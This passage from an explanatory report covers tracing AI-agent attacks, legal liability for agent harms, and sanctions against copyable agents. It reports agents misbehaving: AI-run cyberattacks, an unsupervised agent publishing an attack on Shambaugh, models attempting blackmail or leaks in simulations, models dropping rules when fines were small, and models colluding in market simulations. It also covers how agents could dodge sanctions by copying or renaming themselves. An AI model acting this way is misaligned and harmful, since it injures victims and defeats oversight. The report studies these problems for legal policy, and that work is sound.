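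### When the operator is hiding

Tracing is harder when someone uses agents to commit a crime and does not want to be found. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and spent ten days investigating, closing accounts as it identified them. The attackers had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

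Anthropic could connect the attacks because they all ran through accounts it controlled. But it named no individual, and it published no technical evidence that would let outsiders check its conclusion about China. An assessment like this is enough to justify closing accounts and warning victims, but a court would need admissible evidence against a particular defendant.

In several later cases, investigators found attackers because the attackers had left their own systems exposed. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, relaying a Reuters report, describes one such case in *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială*. Security researcher Snorre Fagerland was searching the internet for exposed installations of Cairn, a free platform for running agents, when he found a hacker whose agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites. The hacker typed instructions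 of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and left the rest to the agents. Fagerland could watch the operation, and Reuters identified several victims from the hacker's activity, but the report describes the hacker only as a Chinese speaker.

A similar mistake exposed a campaign against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the security company Acronis found a misconfigured server holding more than 90,000 files, including chat histories and about 9 gigabytes of logs. Acronis concluded that one Taiwanese operator ran the campaign. Commercial models had refused his hacking requests, so he turned to weaker models running locally. The AI providers therefore couldn't see the most incriminating work, but Acronis found evidence of it because he had kept the records himself and failed to secure them.

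Google's investigators also started from a server. Otto reports that the system on it, exploit_agent, left conspicuous traces because it put speed ahead of stealth (*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that the system used locally installed models and that Google had not attributed the attack to any group or country (*Google phát hiện cuộc tấn công hoàn toàn tự động bằng AI*, 2026).

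| Case | Date of the act | Date of attribution | Who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | Detected mid-September 2025 | Published November 2025 | Anthropic | Activity on its customers' accounts; grounds for naming China not published |
| Article attacking Shambaugh | February 2026 | No named person | An anonymous operator came forward | The operator's own statement, which Shambaugh could not verify |
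| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | Disclosed 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | Its account of its own tests |
| Medicare statistics site | 18 June 2026 | Recorded by 12 August; agency emailed 10 September | OpenAI | Review of its past agent runs |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026; public on 21 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face | Matching credentials, a shared storage account and a server name |
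| Attack on 1,200 websites | From 25 September 2026 | October 2026, to an unnamed Chinese speaker | Fagerland | Control platforms left open on the internet |
| Twelve-agent campaign | Before November 2026 | November 2026, to an unnamed Taiwanese operator | Acronis | Files and chat histories on a misconfigured server |
| exploit_agent | Before November 2026 | November 2026, to unnamed Russian speakers | Google | A server running the system |

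The dates in the table measure different things. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to connect it with its own agents. The Australian government waited twelve weeks to hear about the Medicare incident, but OpenAI had known for about four of those weeks, so better tracing would not have removed that part of the delay. In the last three cases, the attribution gives only a language or nationality, so a claimant would not know whom to serve with court papers.

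Language may also become a less reliable clue. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders, head of the security company RunSafe, warns that AI can help attackers imitate another group's style, language and choice of infrastructure. This used to take considerable expertise. Tim Chang of the technology company Thales says defenders can use AI too, to find patterns in traffic that they would otherwise miss. Neither offers figures, so it is unclear which side has gained more. Either way, matching credentials and payment records are better evidence than the language of a prompt.

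### Which cases are missing

In each incident that investigators tied to a particular company, an AI developer held the records, examined them and chose to publish what it found. That is encouraging for tracing agents that run on a large provider's service, especially when the provider is also the operator. It is much weaker evidence that agents on private hardware or stolen accounts can be traced, where investigators have depended on the operator's carelessness.

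Published cases also overstate how often tracing works, because untraced attacks are less likely to appear among them. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose agents carry out 100 attacks, 40 through providers that keep good logs and 60 through private or hijacked systems. If investigators trace 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, they trace 36 attacks with a provider's logs and 6 without. Someone who studied only those 42 attacks would find provider logs in 86% of them and might conclude that tracing usually works, although investigators had failed in 58 of the 100 cases.

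Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) expect some future attacks to be harder to trace than the one on Hugging Face. A malicious operator could hide his involvement, or an AI system with no human principal could run itself on poorly monitored computers. They propose agent identifiers because victims of an untraceable agent would have no recourse. Some victims may not know they were harmed, so the table may omit some incidents. It would probably omit the Medicare breach too if OpenAI had not reviewed its old training runs.

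## Who is legally responsible once the people are known

Successful tracing may identify a developer, a deployer, a user and perhaps the supplier of a tool the agent relied on, all for the same act. A court then has to decide which of them must pay.

Suppose a man on holiday asks an assistant app to get his flat ready for his return. His plumber has emailed him about a cracked pipe, and the assistant has read the email but does not pass the warning on. The app's agent gives the job to a second company's home-control agent, which can open the water valve and turn on the heating. The home-control agent asks a third company's agent whether the leak sensors have found anything. They have not, because the water is off, but the home-control agent takes this as an all-clear and opens the valve. The cracked pipe floods the flat below, causing $9,000 of damage.

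Every message in this chain was true, and the flood came from how the agents combined them. Srinivasan analyses chains like this in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. Agents choose one another as they work, so no human decided that these three companies' systems should do the job together. We can isolate the legal question by assuming that the neighbour downstairs has complete logs and can name the man and all three companies.

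### Negligence, product liability and agency law

A negligence claim depends on how carefully each of them behaved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's existing rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or themselves. The home-control company faces the greatest risk of liability, because its agent turned on the water in an empty flat after relying on a reading taken from dry pipes, and a reasonable testing programme might have caught that mistake. The assistant company may also have been careless if it never checked whether its agent passes on warnings when it delegates a task. The man may share the blame if he had read the plumber's email. The sensor company gave an accurate answer and probably owes nothing, unless it knew that other agents treated "no leak" as permission to open a valve.

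The court can divide the blame. If it assigns 60% to the home-control company, 30% to the assistant company and 10% to the man, their shares are $5,400, $2,700 and $900. California makes wrongdoers jointly liable for economic losses, so the neighbour could still collect the full $9,000 from any one of them, and that party could then seek the others' shares from them. This protects her if the home-control company has no money.

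Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. The neighbour has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the flood. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. If it does, what the neighbour has to prove depends on the type of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful the maker was. For a design defect, the claimant often has to show that a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to proving negligence. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under that approach, if the home-control agent's training had never covered homes with the water off, the neighbour could win without proposing a safer design.

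The maker of a sound component is usually not liable for what someone else builds with it, which would protect the sensor company. But courts developed that rule for components that a manufacturer had chosen in advance. In the flood, the assistant company's agent assembled the system in real time from services that its developer had never specified. Srinivasan points out that a court would have to decide whether the developer still counts as the assembler.

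Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the US rules. Under these rules, a principal (the person an agent acts for) is liable for the agent's wrongs if the agent acted within its authority or the principal approved the act afterwards. The principal is also liable for negligently choosing, training or supervising the agent. The rules apply only to agents that are legal persons, so Kolt uses them as a model for new law.

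The rules on subagents give an uncertain answer about the flood. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when he cannot reach the principal. The man authorised the assistant, but he may never have heard of the home-control company. The rule on negligent selection is more useful to the neighbour because it lets a court ask why the assistant company allowed its agent to give control of a water valve to a service nobody had vetted.

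Agency law could also reward bad behaviour if applied without care. A principal's liability depends partly on how much control he has over the agent, so operators could escape liability by failing to control their AI programs, as Matthew Oliver warns in a passage Kolt quotes. Kolt would instead allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the flood, this would place liability on the assistant and home-control companies ahead of the man, because they could have changed how their agents behave and he could not. However, Kolt sees a difficulty with the standard of care. Human specialists must meet a higher standard than generalists, and if the same applied to AI, wealthy developers might avoid building specialised agents and leave that work to poorer companies with less safe products.

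### The case for regulating only humans

Under each of these bodies of law, a person or company pays. Balkin thinks the law should focus on these people and companies. In a 2016 lecture that Kolt quotes, he said that "the problem is not the robots; it is the humans".

Many laws depend on a wrongdoer's state of mind, which complicates this view. In the United States, a senator who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. If an agent invents an accusation and publishes it, its operator may not have read it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that today's agents lack intentions in the human sense, so laws of this kind could shield the people who use them from liability. They propose relying on objective standards, so that nobody owes less care because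 he used an AI agent instead of a human one. Under these standards, a court asks what risk the defendant created and whether he took enough care to reduce it.

Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar result by a different approach in *The Phantom Agent*. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular law. The court could then attribute that conduct to a responsible party without making the system a legal person. In their view, attribution serves the same practical purpose as proposals for AI personhood.

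Herbosch also thinks the existing law needs only targeted changes. He argues that most cases fit the traditional framework, though critics object that AI systems are too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary rules on causation. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), he says that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people often assume. The flood supports this view, since a home-control system that opens the wrong valve is a familiar kind of faulty product. The article attacking Shambaugh is harder to treat as a product defect. A court could call it a defect in the agent, but the operator had assembled the agent from several companies' models and chosen to leave it unsupervised.

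Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, worry about the language of agency. They argue that the more independence the law ascribes to software, the harder companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. Air Canada has already tried this. Its website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline then refused to pay it. Air Canada suggested to a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

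### Why an agent is harder to manage than an employee

An employer who is liable for employees' mistakes can prevent some of those mistakes by rewarding good work, watching for bad work and dismissing people. Kolt argues that these methods work less well on AI agents, which would weaken the effect of holding their principals liable.

Financial incentives work on employees because employees want money, while an AI agent pursues whatever its training and instructions have led it to pursue. A developer who tried to give an agent an interest in its own wealth would, by succeeding, give it a reason to put that wealth ahead of its user's interests, which is the conflict that agency law exists to control. Motivation is also often not the problem. Nothing in the story suggests that the home-control agent wanted a flood; it misunderstood a sensor reading, and a bonus would not have corrected that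 mistake.

The speed and number of AI agents make them hard to monitor. Monitoring also defeats part of the purpose of using agents, which is to do work that people cannot do or do not want to spend time on. Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see a basic problem in asking humans to check systems designed to outperform humans. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they check, and people who trust them may become less watchful.

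Holding humans liable can still be useful despite these arguments, because a company that cannot motivate its agent can still restrict what the agent may do. Kolt acknowledges that agents can also keep detailed records of their own activity, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with employees. The home-control company could run its agent in a thousand simulated empty flats before selling it, and the threat of a $9,000 claim gives the company some reason to do so, whatever the agent cares about. Kolt's arguments therefore support placing more of the liability on companies, which can test and redesign agents, and less on users.

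### When the agent has no legal duty to break

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not careless. The doctrine applies only if the employee committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence, while doing the job. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that an AI agent cannot commit a tort because the law currently places no duties on it. The neighbour could have sued the employer of a human caretaker who carelessly opened the valve, but because an AI agent opened it, she has no tort on which to base that claim.

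O'Keefe compares two ways to close the gap. Under what he calls the fictive approach, a court asks whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. This requires no new legal category and matches ordinary speech, since someone who says that a chatbot infringed copyright probably means something similar. In the flood example, the court would ask whether a careful caretaker would have relied on a leak sensor attached to a dry pipe.

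Under the actual approach, which O'Keefe prefers, the law would place duties on AI agents themselves, making them "legal actors" with duties but not necessarily any rights. His main reason is that agents may soon do things no human could, such as copying themselves and delegating work to the copies, talking to hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memories. A jury would struggle to say how a reasonable human would have done any of these things. The fictive approach also cannot enforce a law written only for AI agents, because no human could break it.

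The flood shows why the human comparison is difficult. One caretaker who had read the plumber's email, checked the sensor and opened the valve would clearly have been careless, but if three people had each known only what one of the agents knew, perhaps none of them would have been. The answer depends on whether the court compares the chain with one human or with three. A legislature following the actual approach could avoid the comparison by requiring any agent that delegates a task to pass on the hazards it knows about. But a court would still have to decide which agent owed that duty, and O'Keefe accepts that the law may need rules on when to treat several instances as one actor.

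Besides relying on employer-type liability, the neighbour can sue the home-control company for its own negligence or for a defective product, without showing that the agent did anything unlawful. Either repair would therefore matter most where an agent caused harm even though every human involved had been careful and no product was defective.

O'Keefe also wants agents to refuse illegal actions. *Law-Following AI* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that developers should design them to do so. An instruction to refuse anything illegal is clearer if the law specifies what an agent may not do, which is useful even if every penalty continues to fall on a human or a company.

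### The humans behind legal persons

The law has long given rights and duties to things other than humans. In an article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, the economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples include the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), the modern company, the Hindu idol, the *waqf* (an Islamic endowment) and the river. New Zealand's Whanganui River has been a legal person since 2017, and two people act on its behalf.

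*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a company's officers can be personally liable for what they do on its behalf. Rajagopalan thinks AI agents reverse the usual arrangement, in which an entity such as a river has legal status but can act only through its representatives. An AI agent can act without legal status, and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge.

Rajagopalan divides deployments into three classes. In the first, one company both builds and deploys the agent, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. In the second, the developer and the deployer are different but known, as with a shopping app built on another company's model. In the third, nobody can identify a developer or deployer. She tests all three against agency law, product liability, negligence, strict liability and enterprise liability, which makes a business bear the costs of the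 risks it creates. In the third class, every doctrine fails at some point because nobody is there to bear responsibility. Making the agent a legal person would not help by itself, since it would still have no representative, no assets and nobody able to stop it.

Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) gives examples of how agents could end up without a responsible human. Someone might release an agent on purpose, or a person who meant to supervise one might die. A chain of agents might grow so long that nobody could connect the last one to the creator of the first. Another example is an agent whose registered owner is a shell company with no money to pay a claim. That agent formally belongs in one of Rajagopalan's first two classes, but its victim may be no better off than someone harmed by an agent in the third. Sorting cases by whether the company is known therefore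 doesn't account for known companies that cannot pay.

Her own remedy draws on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. Its six layers, which include registration, financial responsibility and a way to suspend the activity, are meant to ensure that every chain ends with a human.

### Laws that reduce the need for exact tracing

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to find someone to sue. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product even when a company supplies it as an online service. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Their liability is strict, so a claimant must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not find out which company was careless.

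If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither is established in the EU, she can claim against the business that handled warehousing and delivery. A distributor, and in some cases an online platform, may become liable if it does not name its own supplier or a responsible business in the EU within a month. This helps a victim who cannot afford a series of court orders, because the distributor has to find the next company in the chain or risk liability itself. The rule may help less when someone downloaded an agent directly from a foreign developer, since there may be no importer or distributor.

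*Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) explains that the directive also helps claimants get evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence it holds. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The downstairs neighbour could use this to get the home-control company's logs. It is less clear what happens if the company has already deleted them under its normal policy. The directive may still help her, because a court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely.

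The directive would do little for most of the victims described so far. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes Hugging Face. It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. The seller who spent $80 on a van suffered none of these, and neither did Shambaugh if the article damaged only his reputation. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product may be liable for it.

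Several governments were late in putting the directive into national law. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, ten member states had published drafts by June 2026, but only Hungary had adopted its law. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated it would be on time. The delay matters because a victim generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Until her country adopts the rules, she depends on its existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

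Negligence claims stay under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to bring software and AI under strict product liability. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, so the law has not yet changed.

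California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is much narrower. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. A claimant therefore does not have to establish how far the agent acted on its own before holding a person or company responsible. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple safeguard that will hold up as the technology changes.

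She still has to prove the rest of her case, because AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new ground for liability. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. The foreseeability argument may in effect restore the defence that AB 316 removes. The home-control company, though barred from arguing that its agent opened the valve by itself, could still argue that nobody could have predicted that it would. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

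Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when several companies' agents interact. Read literally, it seems to bar all three companies in the flood from using the defence, since each developed or used an AI system that allegedly contributed. The harder problem is that each can still blame the other two, and without a record of what passed between the agents, a court has little basis for deciding who is at fault. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could make all the developers jointly liable, divide liability according to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. Under that presumption, the neighbour could begin by suing the assistant company.

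## Whether a sanction works on an agent that can be copied or deleted

If the downstairs neighbour wins her case, the assistant company pays her and has a reason to fix its product. The agent that failed to pass on the plumber's warning loses nothing, and its instance probably ended long before the hearing. A court could try to sanction the agent as well. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists the possible sanctions as disabling or deregistering agents, barring them from certain activities, confiscating their assets, and modifying or destroying them. Each sanction works only if its target still exists when the sanction is applied, and an operator can copy or delete many of these targets in seconds.

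### What each sanction needs

A fine can be collected from an agent only if the agent owns money that a court can still reach at the time of judgment. Agents currently own nothing, so the principal pays the fine. If the law allowed agents to hold assets, perhaps through a company, an agent facing a claim could transfer everything it had to a copy of itself. Courts can reverse such transfers, which human debtors also attempt, but they would first have to find the copy. Deleting the agent would leave its money in place, so the victim could still collect, but the loss could no longer influence the agent's behavior.

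Excluding an agent works only if the platform can recognise it when it returns. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe three degrees of exclusion: restricting an agent to low-value dealings, removing it for a time, and barring it permanently. They also explain that a developer could escape all three by changing 1% of the parameters of a sanctioned "Model A" and releasing it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. An operator can achieve the same effect without changing the model by deleting the banned agent and opening an account for an identical one.

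Deleting an agent requires control of every copy of it. Ending one of MJ Rathbun's sessions would have achieved little unless someone also deleted the files that restored its personality. If an agent runs on an open-weight model, no court can reach every downloaded copy of the weights.

Deletion is not always a loss to an agent. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all instances of a model share the same goals, ending one conversation barely matters to those goals, whereas an agent whose goals are specific to that conversation loses everything. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose safety risks. This removes a reason to resist shutdown only if the goals belong to the weights rather than to a single conversation. Many agents also stop running once they finish a task, so deleting them afterwards takes nothing from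 them.

Retraining changes a model's weights so that it behaves differently. It works if the fault lies in the weights and the developer still controls them. It would not remove "Don't stand down" from an agent's own files, and copies that people downloaded earlier would keep the old weights. The model may also learn a narrower lesson than its developer intended, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room and then urinates in the bedroom instead. Copying can help, because a successful correction reaches every instance the developer runs from then on, though this also changes the model for millions of customers who did nothing wrong.

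For programs that learn by trial and error, the penalty can be part of the training. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and others in which pricing programs learned to collude without being told to. The researchers then penalised any program that priced above the market average, and collusion fell close to zero as they raised the penalty. But a court, unlike the researchers, usually would not control how the programs learn.

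An agent can also lose permissions, such as access to a payment service, to shared memory or to a channel for contacting other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a graduated version, in which each business that deals with the agent narrows the agent's permissions in proportion to a verified breach and restores its standing after it makes amends. Copying is less of an obstacle to this sanction. If fifty copies use the same key to a payment service, cancelling the key stops all fifty, and nobody has to work out which one misbehaved. Cancelling it also stops any legitimate work the others were doing. The operator can evade the sanction by getting another key under another name, so it depends, as exclusion does, on new names being hard to obtain.

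### When a new name costs almost nothing

Economists studied this problem in people before it arose with AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who claimed in an online support group to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. After the group found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, was expelled, and joined another, where she was last heard saying she was dying of AIDS. Each expulsion set her back only by the time it took to register again.

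Their model pairs players at random in each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to a name. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives.

If players cannot change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. This sustains cooperation as long as no more than half of the players leave after each round. If more left, too many cheaters would be gone before anyone could punish them.

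If players can change their names freely, one can take the 2 points, change his name and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. Exclusion then does him no harm, and the established players have to protect themselves by treating newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick describe an arrangement called "paying your dues", in which a newcomer cooperates with established players, who are allowed to cheat him some of the time. A player who cheats and changes his name has to go through this again, so he no longer gains by cheating. Sellers on eBay could similarly wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to established buyers at once.

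Honest newcomers bear the cost of this. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does appreciably better. If full cooperation is worth 1 point a round to the average player, the most that players can achieve with free names is about

1 − α / (2 − α).

That is 0.95 when 10% of players leave each round and 0.86 when 25% leave. The loss grows as players stay for less time, because more of the people they meet are newcomers. The proof covers turnover of up to 30%, and turnover would be far higher in a market full of agents that each exist for one task. Dues cannot discipline an agent that will never enjoy the good standing they earn. The reputation would have to belong to something that lasts longer, such as the deployer.

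A platform could instead charge for each new name, which would let players trust newcomers, but a fee high enough to deter the rich may exclude the poor. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to rich ones, and the average player stays for ten rounds, worth 10 points in total. A rich player gains 1 extra point by cheating once, and the fee must be at least 100 to cancel that gain. A poor player would lose 100 points by paying the same fee, ten times what her whole stay is worth.

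One proposal is a certificate that gives each person one name per community without revealing who the person is. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and then signs the new name without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Anyone expelled under that name can return only under an uncertified one, which other members distrust. For AI agents, the limit would have to be one certificate per person or company, because if each agent could have one, a copy could apply for its own.

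### What a bond has to cover

Friedman and Resnick also mention in a footnote that a player could post a bond for each new name and forfeit it if a central authority found that he had misbehaved. They note that an ordinary fee needs no such authority, which was an advantage because many internet users distrusted central authorities.

Suppose an agent on the second-hand marketplace takes $500 for a dishwasher that does not exist. The marketplace detects 30% of such frauds and bans the accounts responsible, but a new account costs only $2. The expected cost of the ban is 60 cents, so the fraud is profitable. It would still be profitable if the marketplace caught every fraud, because the expected cost would rise only to $2.

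Now suppose the marketplace requires a $2,000 bond for each account and keeps all of it when it detects a fraud. The expected cost of a fraud is 30% of $2,000, or $600, which is more than the fraud brings in. By Becker's condition, any bond above about $1,667 would deter the fraud.

Copying changes the result because an account that can run several copies at once can defraud a different buyer with each copy before the marketplace reacts, but can lose its bond only once. The table is based on the assumptions that the marketplace has an independent 30% chance of detecting each fraud and that the operator keeps the proceeds.

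| Arrangement | Proceeds | Expected cost | Does the fraud pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, with a new account for $2 | $500 | $0.60 | Yes |
| $2,000 bond, one copy | $500 | $600 | No |
| $2,000 bond, two copies | $1,000 | $1,020 | No, but only just |
| $2,000 bond, three copies | $1,500 | $1,314 | Yes |
| $2,000 bond for each of three copies | $1,500 | $1,800 | No |

The marketplace could require a bond for every copy, but it would then have to know how many copies were trading. Limiting the number of open sales per account is simpler. Either way, the bond has the same drawback as an entry fee. A person who wants to sell one $80 appliance must first post a $2,000 bond, which she loses if the marketplace wrongly decides she committed fraud.

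### The case for sanctioning the agent itself

An operator that posts a bond has a reason to prevent fraud. Arbel and colleagues think the law must also give the agent a reason to prevent it. They argue that principals cannot foresee or monitor everything their agents do, that goal-pursuing systems respond to penalties, and that a sanction works only if it falls on the unit whose goals led to the act.

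Good evidence shows that agents do things nobody asked for. Arbel and colleagues cite simulations in which leading models with conflicting goals sometimes attempted blackmail or leaked sensitive information. But a company that cannot foresee each act can still test and restrict its agent, so holding the company liable remains useful. The argument for also sanctioning the agent is stronger when the principal has no money, cannot be found or has already taken all reasonable care.

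The claim that agents respond to penalties does not assume that they are conscious or respect the law. An agent may move work to a cloud service if old hardware makes a tool slow, and Arbel and colleagues expect it to adjust to legal penalties in the same way. For a penalty to work, they say, the agent must learn of it while working, and it must obstruct the agent's goal. The second condition is hard to meet with short tasks. An agent told to buy a dishwasher by Friday has achieved its goal once the dishwasher arrives, so a fine the following year does not obstruct it. The fine would obstruct the agent's goals only if they extended to its principal's finances or to later tasks.

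Arbel and colleagues use imaginary identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why a sanction must fall on the right unit. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If instead both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, no matter which, Anna will confess to things Betty did so that Betty stays free to pursue their common aim. Anna may also give Betty all her property before a court can seize it. The law should treat the twins as two people in the first case and as one in the second, when it has to punish both to deter either.

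A Brazilian court faced a similar problem with identical twins. In a paternity case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a DNA test could not show which twin was the father and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

Two copies of a shopping agent that work for rival bidders resemble the indifferent twins. Copies that share a task, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, are more like the twins with a common aim. Arbel and colleagues' logic is sound, but it makes sanctioning agents harder. A court would have to know which agents share goals before it could target the penalty, and outsiders can seldom tell. Sanctions that only incapacitate, such as cancelling a shared key, don't require that knowledge.

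### How language models respond to penalties

Arbel and colleagues invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models adapt to changing legal incentives. Results from controlled experiments are more mixed.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of a company's purchasing assistant and had each choose a toner cartridge supplier from a list of five. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked an environmental certificate, and the cheapest with a certificate charged $5,200. The researchers varied the wording of a rule about certificates and the information the models had about enforcement, which ranged from an unlikely audit with a $2,400 fine to a likely audit with a $7,200 fine. They ran each combination 25 times, so each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points.

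When the rule was a command that didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the small fine reduced compliance in several of them. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% compliance to 34%, then returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit likely. When the rule was worded more neutrally, the small fine reduced compliance in half of the models, including Kimi K2.5, which fell from 93% to 40%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. Other models hardly reacted. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose a certified supplier at least 90% of the time at every level of enforcement when the rule was a command.

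Under the neutral wording and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance also rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined. Punishing one actor may therefore deter another that hears about it after all. Under the same wording and fine, with no further instruction to obey the law, deadline pressure reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less.

These results show that the text given to a model can change its decision, but not that a penalty on the model itself would deter it, because the fines would have fallen on the company. Nobody actually paid a fine, and the models had no history of earlier penalties when they made the choice.

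*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties that agents actually incurred, though only in a simulation. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold two products over many rounds and chose how much of each to make. Such firms often divide the market without being told to collude, each specialising in one product. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three sets of rules. The first had no rule against collusion, and the second put a written ban in the prompt. Under the third, a program watched the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits and, if necessary, a suspension that forced a firm's production to zero. Firms could earn back their good standing.

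Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rule, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. On average, all six combinations of models colluded less under enforcement than under either alternative. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times. These runs come much closer to deterrence than a single purchasing decision does, because the firms kept notes from round to round and could see the consequences of their earlier choices.

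But the experiment had conditions that enforcement against real agents lacks. No firm could move its profits out of the program's reach or leave and return under another name, and the program saw every sale. The program also looked for some of the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those patterns. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of losing money from the effect of the notices each firm received about its status and how to recover.

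Penalties that players impose on one another seem to work less well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares models with people in a game of voluntary contributions. When human players could punish one another, contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens. Among the models, they fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Some models punished the most generous contributor from the first round, which would discourage generosity if the punishment affected behaviour. These results are relevant to proposals that rely on agents to police each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether one agent's disapproval changes another's later conduct.

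*Law in Silico* (2025) found that simulated crime rates fell steadily as the stated punishment became more severe. Its models were predicting how people in a given country would behave, so the result mainly shows that the models have learned how humans respond to punishment.

### Objections to punishing AI

Kolt doubts that fines or imprisonment would work on agents, just as he doubts that payment would, because agents do not by default value money or freedom. Lawyers once raised a similar objection about companies. John Coffee's 1981 article *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick* takes its title from a remark about why companies have no conscience, attributed to the eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor Lord Thurlow. Companies nevertheless respond to fines because they need money. Arbel and colleagues make the same argument about agents, which need computing power to pursue any goal.

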